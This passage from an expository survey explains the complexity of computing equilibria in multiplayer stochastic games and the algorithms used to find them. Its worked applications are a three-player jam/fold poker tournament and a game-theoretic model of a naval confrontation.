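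Their proof also builds circuits. In the states that represent nodes, the other player earns 1 for matching the controller's action. If the controller almost always chooses action 1, the other player could earn almost 1 by always choosing it, so in equilibrium they must choose it most of the time. The other player's probabilities therefore copy the controller's, whatever correlation the mediator adds. The result for a constant average gain depended on a version of PCP for PPAD stated for Pure-Circuit. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that this version is equivalent to the one for circuits with values between 0 and 1, so OpenAI's theorem removes this condition as well.

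With a small change to the mediator, learning algorithms can efficiently find a coarse correlated equilibrium of these single-controller games. The mediator picks one profile of stationary strategies at random before play starts and uses it throughout. This initial draw links the recommendations in different states, which a stationary mediator cannot do.

### Exact equilibria with two, three and four players

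Hansen and Nie prove that finding even an exact stationary equilibrium is in PPAD for two-player turn-based games. They search first for the values of the states and then for the strategies.

In a state that player 1 controls, player 1's value is that of the best action. Player 2's value is a weighted average of what player 1's best actions give player 2, with weights that depend on player 1's strategy. The weights and the values are both unknown, so the equations again contain products of unknowns. Hansen and Nie avoid these products by requiring only that player 2's value lie between the lowest and the highest that player 1's best actions would give player 2. Some mixture of these actions then gives player 2 that value, and player 1 is willing to use it because the actions are all equally good for player 1. Once the values are known, linear programming finds the mixtures.

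A two-player turn-based game with rational data therefore always has a rational stationary equilibrium. Lemke's algorithm, a path-following method for linear complementarity problems, could in principle find one. It is not known whether a version of the algorithm works well in practice.

With three players, one player's mixed strategy has to give the right values to two other players at once, which may be impossible. Hansen and Nie construct three-player games in which the players take turns around a circle and each can either end the game or pass. The only stationary equilibrium of such a game can have irrational probabilities. In one game, every player passes with probability about 0.918, which involves √2. Exact equilibria like this cannot be the output of a problem in PPAD, although approximate ones can.

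Adding a fourth player makes the problem harder. Hansen and Nie give this player a choice between a fixed reward and a random draw among several three-player games, whose values involve different square roots. The player's equilibrium choice shows whether a sum of square roots is larger than a given number. Nobody knows how to decide this in polynomial time, and the same difficulty arises in simultaneous-move zero-sum games. The exact complexity of finding an equilibrium with three or more players remains open.

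### Rewards that make the problem easy

Some reward structures avoid the hardness. Jin and colleagues consider turn-based games in which each player earns rewards in only one state, which that player controls, and all the rewards have the same sign. These games have a stationary equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Letting players switch to better strategies one after another produces an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. If no transitions are random, another algorithm finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time.

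In the simplest case, each player controls one state and earns 1 whenever play visits it. Let P be the table of transition probabilities under the current strategies, I the identity matrix, and

D = det(I − (1 − s)P).

By Cramer's rule, the discounted number of visits to a player's state is c/D, where D is the same for every player and c does not depend on that player's own strategy. Every player therefore gains by making D smaller. Since each improvement lowers D, a series of improvements can never return to an earlier combination of strategies. Games with such a common measure are called *potential games*. This structure is lost when players also receive rewards in other players' states, and the hardness proof by Jin and colleagues uses rewards in only four states per player.

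Single-controller games also become easy for a stationary mediator if the controller's actions don't affect anyone's rewards. The mediator can then solve a one-shot game among the other players in each state, which leaves the controller with an ordinary planning problem.

### Asking for a particular equilibrium

So far, the problem has been to find any equilibrium. People often want one in which a particular player does well, and this can be much harder to find. Even for a two-player one-shot game, deciding whether some equilibrium gives player 1 at least a given payoff is NP-hard.

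Finding an equilibrium can be impossible in endless games. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) studies turn-based games with chance moves in which each player has a winning condition, such as reaching a target or visiting some state infinitely often. Several players can win the same play. These games always have a Nash equilibrium, but an algorithm may find one in which everybody loses even if there is another in which everybody wins.

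Ummels and Wojtczak therefore ask whether a given game has a Nash equilibrium in which player 0 wins with probability 1. They prove that no algorithm can answer this question for every finite game, whether or not the players may randomise. Their proof for strategies without randomisation uses nine players, and Das, Krishna and two co-authors reduced the number to five in 2015.

The difficulty comes from the players' memory. In one game that Ummels and Wojtczak describe, every equilibrium in which the first player is certain to win needs infinite memory. The question remains undecidable even if each strategy must have finite memory, because that memory can be arbitrarily large.

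If the players may use only stationary strategies, an algorithm can answer the question, but finding an equilibrium with payoffs in a given range is still NP-hard in general. Without randomisation, the problem is NP-hard even with three players who receive payoffs only when play reaches a final state.

The problem is easier if one specifies the result for every player, for example that players 0 and 2 win with probability 1 and player 1 loses with probability 1. An algorithm can then decide whether an equilibrium with that result exists, even when strategies may use unlimited memory. For parity conditions that label the states with a bounded number of different integers, this takes polynomial time.

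## Which algorithms find equilibria when interests are not opposed?

The hardness results in the previous section concern the worst case, and most concern stationary strategies. An algorithm can still find a stationary equilibrium quickly in most games, or find another kind of equilibrium within a guaranteed time.

### Backward induction with a choice at every step

*Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (Kearns, Mansour and Singh, 2000) extends backward induction to games of known length in which the players' interests are not opposed. At the last stage, each state is a one-shot game. The algorithm uses a fixed rule to pick one of its Nash equilibria, and the players' payoffs in that equilibrium become the values of the state. At the stage before, the algorithm adds the expected values of the next state to each cell of the payoff matrix, picks an equilibrium of the resulting one-shot game,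 and passes its values back to the preceding stage.

Any rule for picking equilibria works. No player can gain by deviating after the first stage, because the strategies for the remaining stages already form an equilibrium. The payoffs in the first one-shot game include the payoffs from all later stages, so no player can gain by deviating in the first stage either.

The rule does affect which equilibrium the algorithm finds. In the earlier coordination game, where Top and Left pay both players 1 and play continues with probability 1/2, every stage has three equilibria: Top and Left, Bottom and Right, and a mixed one. With 20 stages, there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) ways to pick one for each stage, and each gives an equilibrium of the whole game. Always picking Top and Left gives values of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2, while always picking the mixed equilibrium gives values that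 approach 0.56.

The running time of backward induction grows with the square of the number of states and linearly with the number of stages, not counting the time needed to find the one-shot equilibria. Finding these is easy when the payoff tables are small but PPAD-complete in general. If the game has no last stage but players discount future payoffs, solving a version that ends late enough gives an approximate equilibrium in Markov strategies.

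For games with too many states to list, Kearns and colleagues replace the exact average over next states with an average over a few randomly drawn ones. The time needed to choose an action doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the number of stages left. Both players must use the same random draws, because a tiny difference in the estimated payoffs can lead them to pick different equilibria, and their strategies may then be poor responses to each other.

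### When the values go round in circles

In zero-sum games, value iteration converges to stationary strategies. When interests are not opposed, backward induction over more and more stages need not do so. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman show this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* with the small turn-based game mentioned earlier, whose only stationary equilibrium is mixed. In that game, player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 chooses in state 2.

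| State and action | Player 1 earns | Player 2 earns | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The discount factor is 3/4. If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send play back and collect the 3 again. But if player 2 always sends, player 1 prefers to keep. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 prefers to keep too, and then player 1 prefers to send. In the stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

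Starting from zero, value iteration never reaches an equilibrium and instead settles into a cycle of five steps. The expected discounted totals for each choice follow, in the order the players would use the steps.

| Step | Player 1 keeps | Player 1 sends | Player 2 keeps | Player 2 sends | Best choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.19 | 5.13 | 4.37 | 2.62 | Keep, keep |
| 2 | 5.59 | 3.84 | 4.49 | 3.49 | Keep, keep |
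| 3 | 6.12 | 3.43 | 4.53 | 4.66 | Keep, send |
| 4 | 5.57 | 6.82 | 4.21 | 4.71 | Send, send |
| 5 | 4.89 | 6.10 | 4.28 | 1.96 | Send, keep |

After step 5, the players return to step 1. Each choice is best given what comes next, so this is an exact equilibrium for players who know which step they are on. Zinkevich and colleagues call it a *cyclic equilibrium*. Play soon enters a loop in which player 1 sends, then player 2 keeps three times and sends. At every step, each player expects more in their own state than the 4 they would get there under the stationary equilibrium.

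A better rule for picking equilibria would not help. At the stationary equilibrium, keeping and sending are equally good for the player who moves, so any mixture is optimal for that player, but only one mixture gives the other player the right incentives. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type there is another with different rewards in which each action has the same equilibrium value but the equilibrium strategies differ. A rule that uses only the values of the actions would choose the same strategies in both games, so it must fail in at least one of them.

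In tests on random turn-based games with two to five states, value iteration reached a stationary equilibrium or a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of cases. When both players chose at once, one of the selection rules led to a cycle or a stationary equilibrium in about 99% of games. In 26% of the largest simultaneous-choice games, none of the rules tested led to a stationary equilibrium. These results don't include a useful general bound on the length of the cycle or the number of rounds needed to find it.

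### Following a path from an easy game

People often want a stationary equilibrium anyway, for example because economists can estimate and simulate a model more easily if behaviour depends only on the state. One approach is to write the equilibrium conditions as equations. Define an action's *gap* as the amount a player would lose by choosing that action now instead of a best one. For every player, state and action,

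(payoff now) + (1 − s) · (expected value of the next state) + gap = value of the current state,

where the gap and the action's probability are not negative and at least one of them is zero. The probabilities in each state also have to add up to one. Any solution is a stationary equilibrium, because players only use actions with a gap of zero.

These equations are hard to solve directly. Herings and Peeters (2000), in *Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, start from an easier game and gradually change it into the real one. They choose a *prior*, an arbitrary guess at how everyone will play. In the game with parameter t, each player expects the others to follow the prior with probability 1 − t at each stage and to use their actual strategies with probability t. Each player therefore has an ordinary planning problem against the prior at t = 0, and the game becomes the real one at t =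 1.

In the earlier coordination game, Top is player 1's best reply if the chance of Left is above 0.438, and Left is player 2's best reply if the chance of Top is above 0.438. Suppose the prior has player 2 choosing Left with probability 0.6 and player 1 choosing Top with probability 0.3. At t = 0, player 1 chooses Top and player 2 chooses Right. As t rises, each player gives more weight to the other's actual choice. Player 2 expects Top with probability 0.3(1 − t) + t, which reaches 0.438 at t ≈ 0.20. Player 1 expects Left with probability 0.6(1 − t), which would fall to 0.438 at t ≈ 0.27 if player 2 kept choosing Right. Player 2 therefore switches first, from Right to Left. Top and Left then remain best replies to each other, and the path ends at the equilibrium that pays them 2.

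To follow such a path by computer, Herings and Peeters use a single number α for each action. If α is positive, the action's probability is α² and its gap is zero. If α is negative, the probability is zero and the gap is α². The conditions on probabilities and gaps then always hold, and the path has no kinks. A game with three players, two states and two actions per player in each state has 18 equations in 18 unknowns, which are 12 α's and 6 values. Adding t as a nineteenth unknown turns the solutions from isolated points into curves.

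For almost all payoffs and priors, these curves never branch or cross, and they can end only at t = 0 or t = 1. There is only one solution at t = 0, so the curve that starts there must end at t = 1, although t may fall for a while on the way. Other curves connect the remaining equilibria in pairs, so almost every game has an odd number of stationary equilibria. In the coordination game, if the prior gives Top and Left a probability of 0.6 each, the main path leads to Top and Left. A second curve runs from Bottom and Right back to t ≈ 0.27, then returns to t = 1 at the mixed equilibrium.

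Like the argument for End of the Line, this one shows that the path reaches an equilibrium but doesn't bound the number of steps. If PPAD contains hard problems, some games have paths that no computer can follow to the end in polynomial time.

In 2000, Herings and Peeters tested the method on five random games with two states, three players and two actions per player, at a discount factor of 0.95. They used five priors for each game. Finding an equilibrium took 1.26 seconds on average, and the five priors led to an average of 1.6 different equilibria per game.

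### Keeping every action in play

*The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure*, by Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues, adds a penalty that grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. Every action therefore keeps a positive probability along the path, and the penalty disappears only at t = 1. Suppose a player chooses once between payoffs of 1 and 0.9, with a penalty of −κ log p for each action, where p is the action's probability. The player picks the better action with probability 0.62 for κ = 0.1, 0.91 for κ = 0.01 and 0.99 for κ = 0.001.

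Actions no longer enter and leave along the path, so the path is smooth and faster to follow. The method is also guaranteed to converge for every finite discounted game, while the earlier guarantee excludes exceptional games. Trying different priors can still find several equilibria.

The free program sGameSolver includes this logarithmic method and a second one based on *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. The second method starts with players who make many mistakes and gradually makes them more accurate. In an example from the program's documentation, it solves a random game with 64 states, two players and four actions each (512 action probabilities and 128 values) in 15 seconds and 247 steps. The documentation describes the second method as more robust and recommends the logarithmic one for finding multiple equilibria.

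A related path-following method, from *An Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, was more than three times as efficient in tests as an earlier tracing procedure. It also solved every game in those tests, whereas PATH, a general-purpose solver for conditions in which one of two quantities must be zero, failed on some. In *Computing perfect stationary equilibria in stochastic games*, Li, Dang and Herings adapt path-following to find *perfect* stationary equilibria, a more demanding kind that excludes some unstable or counterintuitive equilibria.

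An older alternative is to solve a nonlinear program that minimises a quantity equal to zero at a stationary equilibrium and positive otherwise. The constraints are linear, but the quantity is not, and it can have many *local minima* where it is still positive and no small change reduces it. An algorithm that improves its answer in small steps may stop at one of these. The user can recognise the failure because the correct minimum is zero, but has to try again from another starting point. Herings and Peeters developed their method partly because nobody could guarantee that this approach would reach the global minimum.

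### Letting strategies depend on the stage number

The inequalities for a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium contain products of unknowns. If the mediator can use different probabilities at each stage, working backwards from a late cutoff avoids these products. The values of the next stage are then already known, so the inequalities for the current stage are linear.

For s = 0.01 and payoffs between −1 and 1, cutting off at stage 461 gives an error of about 0.01 in the discounted score. A game with 100 states then requires solving 46,100 linear programs.

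Working backwards requires knowing the payoffs and transition probabilities. Often the players know neither and can only play the game repeatedly and observe what happens. The main difficulty is then exploration, because some states may be reachable only if several players choose the right actions at several stages in a row. Daskalakis and colleagues designed an algorithm called SPoCMAR for this problem. It keeps a list of the combinations of stage and state that it knows how to reach, together with strategies that reach them. It treats every other combination as if all players would earn the highest possible payoff from there on. One pass of the algorithm works like this:

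1. Start at the last stage and work backwards.
2. At each stage, play the game many times, using the stored strategies and random play to reach that stage.
3. In the state reached, let each player choose an action with a *no-regret* algorithm, a learning rule whose average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. The payoff it learns from is the current reward plus the estimated value of the next state.
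4. Record the combinations of actions that the players chose. The mediator's new strategy for that state and stage is to draw one of these combinations at random.
5. After reaching stage 1, play the new strategy many times. If it often reaches a combination of stage and state that is not on the list, add it and start another pass. Otherwise stop.

Step 4 produces a coarse correlated equilibrium because no player would have done much better by choosing the same action every time, which is the deviation that such an equilibrium must rule out.

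When the algorithm stops, its values for unexplored states are still too high, but this does no harm. Players who follow the mediator rarely reach those states, so the algorithm's estimates of their expected payoffs are almost correct. A player who deviates might reach them, but would earn at most the values the algorithm assigned. Since a player gains nothing by deviating even at those values, the same holds in the real game. The algorithm must eventually stop, because every further pass adds at least one new combination and there are only finitely many.

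With high probability, the result is an ε-equilibrium. In a discounted game with S states and at most A actions per player, the number of plays needed is at most about

S³A / (s¹⁰ε³),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Ten players with five actions each have almost ten million combinations of actions, but A is only 5. Earlier methods either needed a number of plays that grew exponentially with the number of players or produced strategies that weren't Markov. The bound is still far from practical. Even for S = 10, A = 2 and s = ε = 0.1, it is about 2 · 10¹⁶ plays, and halving s multiplies it by about a thousand. Actual runs may need far fewer.

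SPoCMAR can run without a central planner if the players share a source of random numbers. But it finds only one equilibrium, which may be bad for all players.

### Computing everything that an equilibrium can achieve

Backward induction from a cutoff can miss good equilibria, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) uses a variant in which play continues only while both players cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection pays 0, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. With a discount factor of 2/3, cooperating forever is worth 1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + … = 3, more than the 2 from defecting. But in any version with a last stage, both players defect at that stage and therefore at every earlier one.

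Gan and Majumdar look for the correlated equilibrium that is best for a mediator who sends private recommendations at every stage. The recommendations may depend on the whole history, and the number of histories grows exponentially, so the algorithm can't list a recommendation for each. Instead, it computes a set for every state. Each element of the set is a list of expected discounted totals, one for the mediator and one for each player, that some equilibrium produces when play starts in that state.

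To update the sets, the algorithm treats the current ones as possible promises about the future. A list belongs to the new set for a state if the mediator can choose probabilities for the recommendations, and a promise for every possible outcome of the stage, such that

- the expected rewards plus the discounted promises equal the list;
- no player gains by disobeying a recommendation;
- every promise belongs to the current set for the state that comes next.

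The promise may depend on both what the mediator recommended and what the players did, which allows punishments. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Grim corresponds to promising the payoff from continued cooperation if both players obey and the payoff from permanent defection if either disobeys.

The starting sets matter because the update is not a contraction. In the example above, suppose the only promise allowed is that both players get 0 if the game continues. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting 2, so both defect, and the new set again contains only 0. The algorithm never leaves this set, although a value of 3 is possible. It should instead start with promises that are too high. The largest payoff at any stage is 2, so no total can exceed 6. If both players are promised 6, cooperating is worth 1 + ⅔ · 6 = 5. The next rounds lower the highest equal payoff to 4.33, 3.89, 3.59 and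 so on, converging to 3.

The same holds in general. Adding promises to a set never removes a list from the new set it produces, so if the algorithm starts with every conceivable list, the sets can only shrink. They keep every list that an equilibrium can produce, because the promises that support it are never removed. In the limit, every remaining list is supported by promises that are themselves supported in the same way, and so on forever. The limit therefore contains exactly the lists that equilibria can produce.

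A computer has to stop after finitely many rounds, and the exact sets can become very complicated. Gan and Majumdar round them to a grid, always outwards so as not to lose any equilibrium. Suppose they have scaled the payoffs so that all totals lie between −1/2 and 1/2. For n players besides the mediator, the spacing of the grid is

ξ = s · min(ε, δ/2),

and each round removes at least one grid point from some state's set, so there are at most (1/ξ + 2)ⁿ⁺¹ rounds per state. For s = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this is about 8.2 million for two players and 1.7 billion for three.

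During play, the mediator needs to remember only the current promise. At each stage, a linear program finds recommendations and new promises that approximately deliver the current one. The mediator then observes the players' actions and the next state, and adopts the corresponding new promise. Discounting keeps the total rounding error small.

The mediator's payoff is at most ε below that of the best exact equilibrium, and the incentive conditions fail by at most δ. The small violation δ is necessary. In some games, exact optimal play requires irrational probabilities, and restricting the mediator to rational ones lowers the mediator's payoff from 1/2 to −1/2, the entire payoff range. If the incentive conditions must hold exactly, even getting within a constant factor of the optimum is NP-hard.

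History-dependent strategies also make the problem easier. For some fixed ε and δ, finding a near-optimal stationary correlated equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players and three stages, and allowing Markov strategies doesn't make it easier. Value-set iteration, which allows history-dependent strategies, runs in time polynomial in the size of the game for any fixed number of players, accuracy and discount factor.

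With many players, the grid becomes too large. If only a few players act in each state, the algorithm can ignore anyone who hasn't acted for a long time, because discounting makes the effect on earlier decisions small. The running time is then polynomial in the number of players. But with the values of s, ε and δ above, the algorithm must track the last 63 or so states, so the running time contains roughly the 64th power of the number of states. It is an open problem whether an algorithm can find just one history-dependent correlated equilibrium in polynomial time in all compactly described games with many players.

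The table compares the methods. In practice, the choice also depends on whether the players can follow a clock or a mediator.

| Method | Equilibrium found | Guarantee | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | Nash, in Markov strategies | Exact for a known number of stages | Needs a one-shot equilibrium for every state and stage |
| Value iteration with a search for cycles | Cyclic | Exact for small turn-based games like the one above | No useful general bound on rounds or cycle length |
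| Tracing from a prior | Stationary Nash | Converges for almost all discounted games | The path may be very long |
| Logarithmic tracing | Stationary Nash | Converges for all finite discounted games | The path may be very long |
| Nonlinear programming | Stationary Nash | A minimum of zero confirms an equilibrium | May stop at a local minimum |
| SPoCMAR | Coarse correlated, in Markov strategies | Within ε with high probability, even if the game is unknown | The bound on the number of plays grows like 1/s¹⁰ |
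| Value-set iteration | Correlated, history-dependent | Within ε of the mediator's optimum, with incentives off by at most δ | Work grows exponentially with the number of players |

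## How have equilibria been computed for poker tournaments and naval planning?

Most of the algorithms in the previous section need either a known last stage or players who discount the future. A poker tournament has neither, because players care only about the prizes and nobody knows how many hands it will take to decide them. Ganzfried and Sandholm computed strategies for a tournament's last three players in *Computing an Approximate Jam/Fold Equilibrium for 3-player No-Limit Texas Hold’em Tournaments* (2008). They later checked that, with $100 in total prizes, no player could gain more than about five cents by deviating.

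### The tournament as a stochastic game

The three players have 13,500 chips between them, and anyone who runs out of chips drops out. The winner gets $50, the runner-up $30 and the third player $20.

Each hand of poker is a stage. One player holds the *button*, the next must put 300 chips into the pot (the *small blind*), and the third must put in 600 (the *big blind*). These roles move one place round the table after every hand. The state consists of the three players' stacks, in the order button, small blind, big blind. With stacks in multiples of 300, there are 946 states in which everyone still has chips.

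States can recur. If the button and the small blind both fold, the big blind wins the small blind's 300 chips. If the three players start with equal stacks and this happens in three consecutive hands, each player wins 300 chips once and loses 300 once, so their stacks are equal again.

| Before hand | Player A | Player B | Player C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,500 (button) | 4,500 (small blind) | 4,500 (big blind) |
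| 2 | 4,500 (big blind) | 4,200 (button) | 4,800 (small blind) |
| 3 | 4,800 (small blind) | 4,200 (big blind) | 4,500 (button) |
| 4 | 4,500 (button) | 4,500 (small blind) | 4,500 (big blind) |

The players are back where they started and could repeat this loop forever. Nobody would then win a prize, so the model gives everyone a payoff of 0 for an endless tournament.

The players also have private cards, but they get new ones in every hand, so no private information carries over to the next state.

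In the full game, players can bet any amount in several rounds. Ganzfried and Sandholm let them only fold or *jam*, which means betting all their chips at the start of the hand. This makes sense when the blinds are large compared with the stacks, because a player who bets less will usually have to put in the rest anyway. In 2007, Miltersen and Sørensen computed an optimal strategy of this kind for a two-player tournament with 8,000 chips and the same blinds, where jamming or folding only lowers a player's chance of winning by at most 1.4 percentage points. Ganzfried and Sandholm conjecture, without proof, that the restriction is also nearly harmless with three players.

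### Solving each hand, then the tournament

Their algorithm, later named VI-FP, combines value iteration with a learning rule called *fictitious play*.

1. Start with a guess at what each state is worth to each player.
2. In each state, pretend that the tournament ends after one hand and that the players then receive the current values of the state they reach. Use fictitious play to find an approximate equilibrium of that hand.
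3. Replace the values of each state with the players' expected payoffs in this equilibrium.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than five cents.

The initial guess comes from the *Independent Chip Model*, a rule of thumb used by poker players. It sets each player's chance of winning equal to their share of the chips, then applies the same rule to the remaining players for second place. If the button has 300 chips, the small blind 12,300 and the big blind 900, the big blind finishes first with probability 6.7%, second with 68.5% and third with 24.8%, for an expected prize of $28.85.

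In fictitious play, each player repeatedly finds a best reply to the average of the others' strategies so far and mixes it into their own average. In round 100, the new reply gets a weight of 1/100. The player on the button can be dealt any of 169 strategically different pairs of cards, so they have 2¹⁶⁹ strategies that don't randomise. The algorithm can find the best action for each pair separately, so it doesn't need to list these strategies.

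Fictitious play always converges in two-player zero-sum games, but it may not with three players. If the players' average strategies converge, they form an equilibrium of the hand. In the tournament they converged every time, usually reaching an error of a tenth of a cent within a few hundred rounds. VI-FP needed 21 passes through all the states, and each pass took several hours. Before that, it took 16 processors a month to compute how often each player wins when all three jam.

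### When the values settle on a wrong answer

*Computing Equilibria in Multiplayer Stochastic Games of Imperfect Information* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2009) showed that VI-FP can converge to strategies that are not an equilibrium. Suppose the initial guess is that every state with three players left is worth $100 to each of them, which is more than the first prize. Every player then wants the tournament to continue and folds whenever possible. The next state is again worth $100, so the values don't change and the algorithm stops. But players who keep folding never receive a prize. Value iteration from above fails in the same way when the estimated value of staying put is as high as that of winning.

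Their second algorithm, PI-FP, changes only step 3, which now calculates what the players would receive if they used the new strategies for the rest of the tournament. To do this, the algorithm solves a system of linear equations in which the value of each state is the average value of the states that can follow it. If there are several solutions, it takes the smallest one that isn't negative, so endless folding is worth 0. In the example, this makes jamming look better than folding in the next pass.

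If the strategies in PI-FP converge, they converge to an equilibrium. In the limit, no player can gain by changing their play in a single hand. A deviating player's expected prize from the first n hands, plus the expected value of the state after them, is therefore at most the value of the starting state. Since values are never negative, the expected prize alone can't exceed the starting value, however large n is. In PI-FP, the starting value is exactly what the player expects to get by not deviating, so deviating can't help. This argument doesn't carry over to VI-FP, because the starting value in the VI-FP example was $100, which no player ever gets.

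A third algorithm, FP-MDP, has the same guarantee. It applies fictitious play to the whole tournament, so in every round each player finds a best reply for all the states at once. But none of the three algorithms is guaranteed to converge. A fourth, a no-regret algorithm, doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium with three players.

Ganzfried and Sandholm ran the first three algorithms on 16 processors, with the target that no player could gain more than five cents by deviating. PI-FP reached the target first, and VI-FP took almost three times as long. FP-MDP had not reached it after 20 hours.

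### Checking the strategies afterwards

One can measure how good the strategies are without relying on the algorithm that found them. As in Fink's proof, fixing the other players' strategies leaves one player with a planning problem. This problem has 2,838 states, one for each of the player's three possible positions in each of the 946 combinations of stacks.

The check uses policy iteration, the one-player version of strategy iteration, to solve this problem, starting from the player's computed strategy. The player's gain from deviating is their best possible payoff minus the payoff from the computed strategy, and ε is the largest such gain across all players and starting stacks.

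The check took two iterations for the VI-FP strategies and gave an ε of 4.9 cents, about 0.1% of the first prize. Nobody knows whether every finite three-player game without discounting has approximate equilibria, but this one does, at least at that accuracy.

The result applies to the restricted game, in which even a deviating player can only jam or fold. The model also stops when two players are left and pays them according to the Independent Chip Model. This simplification probably matters little, because Miltersen and Sørensen found that each player's chance of winning a two-player tournament is very close to their share of the chips.

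### How the players behave

Ganzfried and Sandholm also solved a single hand played for money, with one dollar per chip. The table shows how often players jam in each case when all have 4,500 chips.

| Situation | Tournament | Single hand for money |
|---|---|---|
| Button, acting first | 37.6% | 35.5% |
| Small blind, after the button jams | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| Big blind, after the button jams and the small blind folds | 14.5% | 30.8% |
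| Big blind, after both others jam | 2.1% | 19.7% |

Players should be much more cautious about calling in a tournament because chips are not worth a fixed amount of money. Suppose the stacks are 5,000, 4,900 and 100, and the player with 4,900 can call an all-in bet from the largest stack with an even chance of winning. Calling leads almost certainly to first or third place, worth $35 on average. Folding loses almost nothing, and the player with the smallest stack will probably be knocked out soon, so the player who folds can expect to finish first or second with equal probability, worth $40 on average.

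The Independent Chip Model captures this effect but ignores the players' positions. Its values differ from the computed ones by 37 cents on average and by at most $2.99. The largest error occurs in the earlier example, where the big blind has 900 chips and must immediately put 600 of them into the pot. The model gives a value of $28.85 there, while the computed value is $25.86.

Li and Huang (2026), in *ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs*, measure what such errors cost. They use the same 946 states with prizes of $750,000, $250,000 and nothing. With equal stacks, having the button is worth $18,595 more than being the big blind. A player who plans each hand with computed values earns an average of $214 more per hand than one who uses the Independent Chip Model against the same opponents. The player with computed values also did better when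 two language models supplied the opponents' strategies. These comparisons use fixed opponents, so they don't measure how close the strategies are to an equilibrium.

### A naval confrontation

Ganzfried and colleagues applied the method to the naval confrontation described earlier, which they designed with an expert in the field. A blue ship tries to sail freely through the South China Sea, while a red warship, security vessel and auxiliary vessel try to stop it. Each of the four players has 7 to 10 actions, such as staying on course or moving closer.

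In each round, the actions determine the chances that blue wins, that red wins or that the confrontation continues. For example, a warship that "shoulders" the blue ship succeeds with probability 0.30, or 0.15 if blue chooses an action that counters it. Each player on the winning side gets 100, and each player on the losing side gets −100. If the running total of hostility reaches 300, armed conflict breaks out and everyone gets −200. The states are the totals from 0 to 299 and three final states.

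PI-FP can solve each state's hand or round separately, because it uses values from the previous pass. Ganzfried and colleagues therefore divided the states among eight cores of a laptop, which makes this slowest step about eight times as fast. They set all initial values to 0 and checked ε after every pass.

| Algorithm and rounds of fictitious play | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | Pass 10 | Pass 15 |
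|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI-FP, 10,000 | 0.083 | 6.619 | 25.266 | 1.713 | 37.525 | 2.347 | 2.346 |
| PI-FP, 10,000 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.041 | 2.347 | 2.351 | 2.345 | 10.541 |
| PI-FP, 25,000 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 2.308 | 2.308 | 2.306 | 2.307 |
| PI-FP, 50,000 | 0.017 | 6.556 | 25.287 | 2.286 | 32.065 | 2.287 | 2.287 |

The best ε was 0.017, which is tiny compared with payoffs of 100. It came from an early pass, and further passes made the strategies worse. By the last pass, ε was more than a hundred times as large. Checking ε after every pass makes it possible to keep the best strategies.

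In *Computing Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer DAG-Structured Stochastic Games with Persistent Imperfect Information*, Ganzfried (2020) describes the experiments in the conference version of this work more favourably, reporting that every version of PI-FP converged to an equilibrium and no version of VI-FP did.

The naval game is also an easier test than the tournament. Because no state can recur, one could solve the states in a single pass, from a total of 299 down to 0, without guessing any values.

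### Private information that lasts

Ganzfried's 2020 paper makes the naval game harder by giving each ship a private strength of 1 or 2. The strengths are drawn at random at the start and never change. A blue action that succeeds with probability p against a red ship of equal strength succeeds with probability p^(r/b) when the blue ship has strength b and the red ship has strength r. For p = 0.25, a blue ship of strength 2 succeeds with probability 1/2 against a red ship of strength 1, and this falls to 1/16 if the strengths are swapped.

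A ship's behaviour can now reveal its strength. If a strong warship shoulders with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.2, a player who sees this should raise the probability that the ship is strong from 1/2 to 3/4. How to play at a total of 150 therefore depends on how the players behave at lower totals. If all the states were solved at the same time, the beliefs would match the strategies from the previous pass, not the current ones.

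Ganzfried's algorithm instead solves the states in order.

1. Start at a total of 0, where each strength has probability 1/2.
2. Solve the current state by fictitious play, using the current beliefs and the values of later states from the previous pass.
3. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the beliefs in the next state, and go back to step 2.
4. After the last state, recalculate all the values as in PI-FP and start a new pass.

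This works only because the game has no cycles. If play could return to an earlier state, the beliefs there would depend on strategies in later states, so no state could be handled first.

The algorithm can't divide the states among several cores, but a pass through 300 states took only about 20 minutes on one core of a laptop. A second version, which took 23 minutes, stores separate values for each of the 16 combinations of strengths because the same total is worth more to a strong ship than to a weak one.

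Checking the strategies is much harder than finding them. Even with the other three strategies fixed, the remaining player doesn't know the other ships' strengths, so the planning problem has a hidden state. Ganzfried's program tries every action, works out the possible next totals and the new beliefs, and repeats this from each of them. To save time, it ignores transitions with a probability below about 1% and looks further ahead until the result seems to have settled. This was still too slow for the later passes on the full game, so Ganzfried checked a smaller game in which conflict breaks out at 150. These are the estimated gains from deviating from the strategies found after ten passes.

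| Values | Blue ship | Warship | Security vessel | Auxiliary vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per player and state | 4.01 | 1.13 | 5.47 | 0.23 |
| Separate for each combination of strengths | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

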